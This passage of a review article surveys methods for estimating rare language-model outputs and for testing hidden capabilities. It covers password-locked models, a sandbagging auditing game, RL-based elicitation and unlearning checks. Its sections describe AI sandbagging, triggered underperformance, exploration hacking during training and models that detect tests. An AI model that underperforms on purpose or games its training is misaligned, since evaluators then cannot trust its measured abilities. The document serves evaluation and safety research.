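where φ is some measured property of the text and λ sets how strongly the sampler favours extreme values of it. If φ is the log-probability of the text, this is the power distribution with an exponent of 1 − λ. The researchers ran Metropolis–Hastings chains at a series of gradually stronger settings, so that neighbouring sets of samples overlapped, and combined them with 200,000 ordinary draws.

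They tested this on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, using completions of 100 tokens. Among other properties, they measured how hard the text is to read. They could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could with about the same number of generated tokens. But some of the smallest estimates changed by nearly their own size when the chains ran twice as long. Many of the hardest texts were also long repetitions of syllables such as "ru", to which the model gave a high probability.

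Readability changes gradually, so the sampler can move towards extreme values in steps. It can't do this for a phone number, which is either present or absent. Dorman and colleagues note that, for properties like this, the tester needs a smoother substitute measure that rises as the text gets closer to the behaviour.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton studied a simpler problem in which the inputs are random and the model uses greedy decoding. They asked how often the model's next token would be a particular one, such as a word that almost never follows a line of Python code. They chose tokens whose probabilities, measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

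Two of the methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that favour the target token and reweighted the results. Another method split each activation just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counted how many would produce the target token.

Importance sampling gave the best results, followed by the recombined activations, and both did better than ordinary sampling. The researchers scored an estimate q of a true probability p with

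p/q − log(p/q) − 1

which punishes underestimates more than overestimates. On the largest model, which had just four layers, the best method had an average loss of 1.48. A method that overestimated every probability tenfold would score 1.40. This 1.48 was also the result after Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens' true probabilities, which a tester would not normally know.

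*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a loss that needs no such adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and so estimated zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

Their own method starts with points drawn from a distribution fitted to the model's activations. It keeps the points closest to producing the target token, copies them and moves the copies with Langevin steps, then raises the threshold and repeats. If half the points pass each of 20 thresholds, the estimate is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The method can therefore estimate very small probabilities without finding an input that produces the token.

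The new method's estimates were less biased than those from recombining activations, but their errors varied more from token to token. The new method usually did better when the loss weighted underestimates and overestimates about equally, while recombining activations did better when underestimates counted much more. Someone screening for a catastrophic failure might prefer the method that overestimates.

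The true probabilities were uncertain too. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the estimate of its probability has a standard error of nearly 50%. The activation methods also depend on assumptions about what activations look like, and some artificial activations may not correspond to any real text. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their results as estimates, not certified limits.

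When importance sampling finds no instances of a behaviour, the result is harder to interpret than a clean run of ordinary draws. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the samples come from a different distribution. The search may also have missed the behaviour, as with twisted Sequential Monte Carlo.

### An impossibility theorem for rare harms

Kaur proves that, under certain conditions, no affordable number of clean results can provide good evidence that a rare harm is under control. The theorem has five premises:

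1. The harm occurs either at a worrying rate p or at a lower, acceptable rate rp. With r = 0.5, for example, the acceptable rate is half the worrying one.
2. The scoring rule is fixed, and p is the rate under that rule.
3. The trials are approximately independent and have the same probability of harm.
4. The tester can afford at most N trials.
5. A clean result counts as evidence of safety only if it reduces the odds of the worrying rate to at most a fraction τ of what they were.

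A clean run of n trials multiplies the odds of the worrying rate by

[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ ≈ exp(−np(1 − r))

This number falls as n grows, so the best the tester can do is use all N trials. It also gets closer to 1, meaning no evidence, as the harm gets rarer. A clean result therefore can't meet the standard if

p < −log τ / (N(1 − r))

With 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the limit is about 1 in 72,000. For any rarer harm, 100,000 clean trials would cut the odds of the worrying rate by less than half. If the acceptable rate is the guessing baseline b and τ is 0.05, the same calculation gives the earlier formula n ≈ 3/(p − b).

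Kaur calls the mathematics elementary, and the conclusion depends on whether the premises hold. The number of samples a tester can draw depends on cost. Angell and colleagues drew more than 3 million answers from each of five small models, but these came from only 313 requests and so are much weaker evidence about other requests. A stricter scoring rule that also counts borderline answers raises p, possibly above the limit, but a clean result then covers a broader kind of harm.

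Reweighted sampling violates the third premise, because harm no longer appears in the samples at the rate p. This let Angell and colleagues estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples. Reweighting doesn't help when none of the samples show the harm.

In an adaptive test, each prompt depends on the previous replies, so an expert who tries 100 connected prompts has run one campaign, not 100 independent trials. Suppose such a campaign would succeed against 90% of models with a dangerous capability and 10% of models without it. One failed campaign then reduces the odds that a model has the capability by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that if the worrying rate were one in 1,000 and the acceptable rate half that, a fixed list of prompts would have to produce about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence.

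These success rates are illustrative. If the campaign also appeared to succeed against 85% of models without the capability, one failure would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A tester therefore needs to measure both rates by running the same campaign on a model known to have the capability and on a control that lacks it. For an unlearned fact, these could be the original model and the retrained control.

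Kaur leaves open how well adaptive tests work for very rare harms. A model that detects a test might follow one strategy throughout, such as refusing everything. Repeating the campaign would then add little evidence, since every failure would have the same cause. The success rate measured on the known model would also be too high for the model under test, and a clean result would be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

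## How sampling compares with fine-tuning as a test for hidden capabilities

An evaluator who reports that a model cannot break into computer systems may mean any of three things:

1. The model will rarely do it in ordinary use.
2. No user can make the model do it without changing its weights.
3. The weights hold no ability to do it.

Sampling can support the claim about ordinary use if the test prompts resemble those of real users. It can't show that no user will elicit the behaviour, because a single untested prompt may be enough, such as one that contains the password of a password-locked model. Samples that don't show the behaviour are even weaker evidence that the weights lack the capability, since anyone who has the weights can try to bring it out with further training. A company that keeps its weights secret mainly needs to know what users can achieve with prompts, but the developer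 of an open-weight model needs to know what the weights contain, because anyone can download and retrain the model.

Users can sometimes supply information in the prompt that a model's weights lack. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data. The resulting models could still do well on test questions if the prompt included a passage with the answer.

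Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, therefore count only "reasonable" prompts. They say a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers to typical prompts for the task, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt gets good answers. A prompt that supplies the capability, such as one that includes a French–English dictionary in a translation test, doesn't count. They note that it is still hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because there may be a better prompt that nobody has found.

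### Unlocking a model with a few correct answers

To test for a hidden capability with fine-tuning, an evaluator trains the model on some correct answers and checks whether it now does well on new problems. The evaluator doesn't have to find a prompt that brings out the capability.

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned password-locked models with about 7 billion parameters, without using the password. The tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice exam questions. For tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The exam questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorise. A single solved problem can hardly teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. Activation noise,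 by contrast, had hardly helped a locked mathematics model.

Demonstrations on one subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even when each had its own password. Demonstrations on a subject that the researchers had never locked were much less effective. Evaluators should therefore take demonstrations from the tasks where the model may have hidden capabilities.

The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. Locked models fine-tuned on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often much worse than they could with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem gets worse as models improve, because eventually nobody can write demonstrations as good as the model's best work.

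These locks may also be easier to unlock than natural ones. The researchers had usually trained a model to be especially good at the task before locking it, which may have made the hidden ability easier to bring back. In a toy experiment, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning, though they still needed little.

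### The auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute published a harder test, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, in December 2025. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a trigger. A team of auditors had to identify those two.

In the first phase, the auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, but they could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging. Coin tosses would have classified 2.5 correctly on average. The rules may have encouraged overconfidence, since the auditors had to be at least 90% confident about every sandbagging model to win.

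In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune. For each test, they trained a model many times on a single correct solution and kept the version with the highest score. Training on one solution per task fully restored the hidden performance of both sandbagging models. For one of them, the researchers found this out only after the game, because the auditors had run out of time. The auditors ultimately got two of five classifications right.

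They still did badly because training also helped honest models. One honest model gained 10 percentage points on a test of difficult science questions. On noughts and crosses, most models scored almost perfectly after training, because the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could copy the winning moves. One of the sandbagging models gained about 35 points from a demonstration but only 13 from its trigger, so training must have done more than restore the ability it was hiding.

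Other kinds of training were less reliable. Training on demonstrations from one test did not always unlock the models' abilities on another. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests unlocked nothing, although it had worked in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), which often used requests much closer to the tests. *The Elicitation Game* also found, as Greenblatt and colleagues had, that a few demonstrations can unlock a password-locked model.

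After the game, the researchers added noise to the weights. On average, the best noisy copy scored 1.09 times as high as the original on tasks where the model was sandbagging, and 1.04 times as high on tasks where it performed normally. A score of 50% would rise to about 55% with sandbagging and 52% without it. An auditor could easily miss a difference that small, or see one by chance. In models that were only prompted to underperform, noise had typically doubled the score.

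To find out what models can do, evaluators can train every model on the tested task and use the higher score, without deciding whether any of them is sandbagging. The researchers recommend that developers do this for now.

### Why reinforcement learning needs some successes

If nobody can write good demonstrations, an evaluator may still be able to grade the model's own answers and reward the good ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had each locked model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This restored most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that could solve hardly any of the problems, though training on a few demonstrations had unlocked the same mathematical ability.

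Fine-tuning on demonstrations doesn't require the model to produce the behaviour by itself first. RL can reinforce only what the model produces, so if the behaviour is unlikely enough, both RL and repeated sampling will fail to elicit it.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how rare a behaviour can be before reinforcement learning fails to strengthen it. The researchers trained small models from scratch on a text game in which a key usually opens a chest. In a few games the key never works but a hammer does, so the player should switch to the hammer after two failures. The researchers varied how often the training games showed this switch, then trained the models further with GRPO, which provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails.

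The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch, calculated before RL began. About 10% of runs learned to switch when the expected number was 10, half when it was about 35, and about 90% when it was 80.

A standard run made 102,400 attempts, so if winning switches are rare, 35 successes correspond to a probability of about 1 in 2,900 per attempt. A tester needs about 2,000 draws for a 50% chance of seeing such a behaviour at least once, so RL needs about 50 times as many attempts to learn it as sampling needs to find it. The 35-success figure applies to this game and to models with at most 85 million parameters, and it changed with the learning rate and other settings.

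RL can bring out a behaviour at prompts where sampling would find nothing, provided that the behaviour sometimes succeeds at related prompts. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from other obstacles to try another tool when the usual one fails.

When the switch was too rare, RL cut its remaining probability by between a quarter and a half. But with four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned with the original number. A failed RL run may therefore show only that the run was too short.

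Experiments with other models support the same conclusion. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four training methods produced no improvement on a task that the base model never solved, including two that gave credit for individual steps. All four succeeded in a setting where the base model initially succeeded about 20% of the time. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the points in a text where RL had changed a model's predictions most. At those points, only about 5% of the tokens preferred by a model trained with a method called DAPO had a probability below 1% in the base model.

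A model could exploit this weakness by deliberately avoiding good answers during training, which researchers call exploration hacking. Training on good demonstrations would not depend on the model's cooperation in the same way, although a model might perform well during training and keep underperforming elsewhere.

### Revealing a capability or teaching it

Fine-tuning may teach a model the capability it is meant to test for. The choice of training method doesn't settle whether this has happened. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can teach behaviour the model would not have produced by itself, while RL may only amplify what the model already does.

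For facts, a tester can rule out teaching by training on some and testing on others. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has to forget that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols,

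I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where θ is the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, Y the answer, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, retrained it on four fifths and tested it on the rest. This retraining can't teach the model the remaining facts, but it can undo whatever was hiding them. On facts from the model's original training, the unlearned models were, after retraining, at least 88% as accurate as the original model given the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods, as long as unlearning had not done much damage to the model's other knowledge.

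Some of that 88% comes from lucky guesses, because the test was multiple-choice. Suppose the original model scores 70% on four-option questions and the unlearned one recovers to 61.6%, which is 88% of the original score. After subtracting the 25% that guessing would give from both scores, the recovered share is 81%, so most of the information was still there.

Unlearning appeared more thorough when the model had learned the facts in an extra round of fine-tuning, as in TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. TOFU results may therefore overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge from a model's main training.

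Splitting works less well for skills, because a solved programming problem can teach something about the next one. A tester can instead limit how much the training can add by training only a few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store about as much as 200 characters of text, so nearly all the ability must come from the rest of the model. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, and ten thousand could hold several pages of text, enough for some new facts. Some of the gap may also come from answer format, which a model can learn without becoming more capable.

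Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring the information that training adds. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, measured in bits, and let L be the trained model's average loss on new examples. After one pass through n examples, the excess description length is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

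Suppose a locked model starts by guessing among four options, which gives a loss of 2 bits per question. If its loss falls to 0.2 bits after five examples and stays there, the EDL is 5 × 1.8, or 9 bits, even if training continues for 1,000 examples. If the loss instead falls steadily from 2 to 0.2 bits over those 1,000 examples, the EDL is about 900 bits. The scores before and after training are the same, but the first pattern suggests that a few examples brought out an ability the model already had, while the second suggests that the model had to learn it.

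A small EDL doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning revealed an existing capability. Training on random labels gives an EDL of zero because there is nothing to learn, so the tester also needs to see a large improvement. The result also depends on the training method. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer, since otherwise learning the format can look like a gain in ability. Their paper develops the theory with toy models, so it doesn't give a cutoff between revealing a capability and teaching one in real models.

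The most direct control is to give the same training to a model that never had the capability. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* suggest how such a model responds. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, whereas a single demonstration can unlock a locked model. Slow relearning doesn't prove that a capability is absent, because developers can also train models to resist fine-tuning. *DETER* (2026) tries to do this during pretraining, using the dangerous texts that filtering would discard. Measured resistance depends heavily on the strength of the attack, so *DETER* tunes the attacker's learning rate and measures how much training the model needs to match one trained on unfiltered data.

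### How inability arguments treat a low score

In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case for an AI system needs objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which they hold. The scope should make clear whether the argument covers ordinary use, determined users, or people who can retrain the model.

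*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous in cyberattacks. Such an inability argument holds only if the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. If a model refuses 10,000 requests for malicious software, that doesn't establish inability, because the refusals may themselves be a safeguard. They would instead support a separate argument that the safeguards work.

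The template moves from broad claims to ones that a test can check:

1. The developer identifies the easiest ways in which the model could help an attacker, for example by helping a non-expert to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
2. The developer chooses exercises that represent the necessary skills, and a score that would indicate dangerous help.
3. The developer tests the model and shows that it stays below that score.
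4. The developer gives separate evidence that the test brought out the model's full ability.

The last step prevents a low score alone from counting as proof of inability. Goemans and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a score may be too low: careless testing and sandbagging. The effort the evaluator must make depends on the attacker. If the attacker is skilled, the evaluator should try many prompts, tools and rounds of fine-tuning, until avoidable failures have disappeared and further work brings little improvement. The developer should document these attempts and let outsiders review them.

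The template treats fine-tuning as evidence against both problems, but it also lists ways that evidence can fail. A government may have better training data than the evaluator. The demonstrations may use a method the model can't follow, even though it could solve the task another way. The training may also fail to carry over to new problems. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the danger threshold low enough to leave a margin for such errors.

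They don't specify how many samples to take per task, although the number can decide the result. In the hacking exercises they propose, the model has to find a hidden string of characters, so an attacker in a similar situation can often tell when an attempt has worked. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, an evaluator who makes ten attempts has a 99% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who makes 1,000 has a 63% chance of at least one success. The evaluator should allow at least as many attempts as a realistic attacker could make, or estimate the success rate per attempt and calculate the chance of at least one success in that many attempts.

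Their claims are also either true or false, without probabilities, and they call this a weakness. As with adaptive tests, an evaluator can estimate how strongly a null result suggests that a capability is absent by running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. A password-locked copy would work, as long as the testers don't know the password.

Even a careful test that finds no hidden capability can become outdated, because a better prompt, tool or training method may later bring out an ability that the test missed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* stresses that engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. A developer who controls access to an AI model can repeat the tests and withdraw the model if necessary, but nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.
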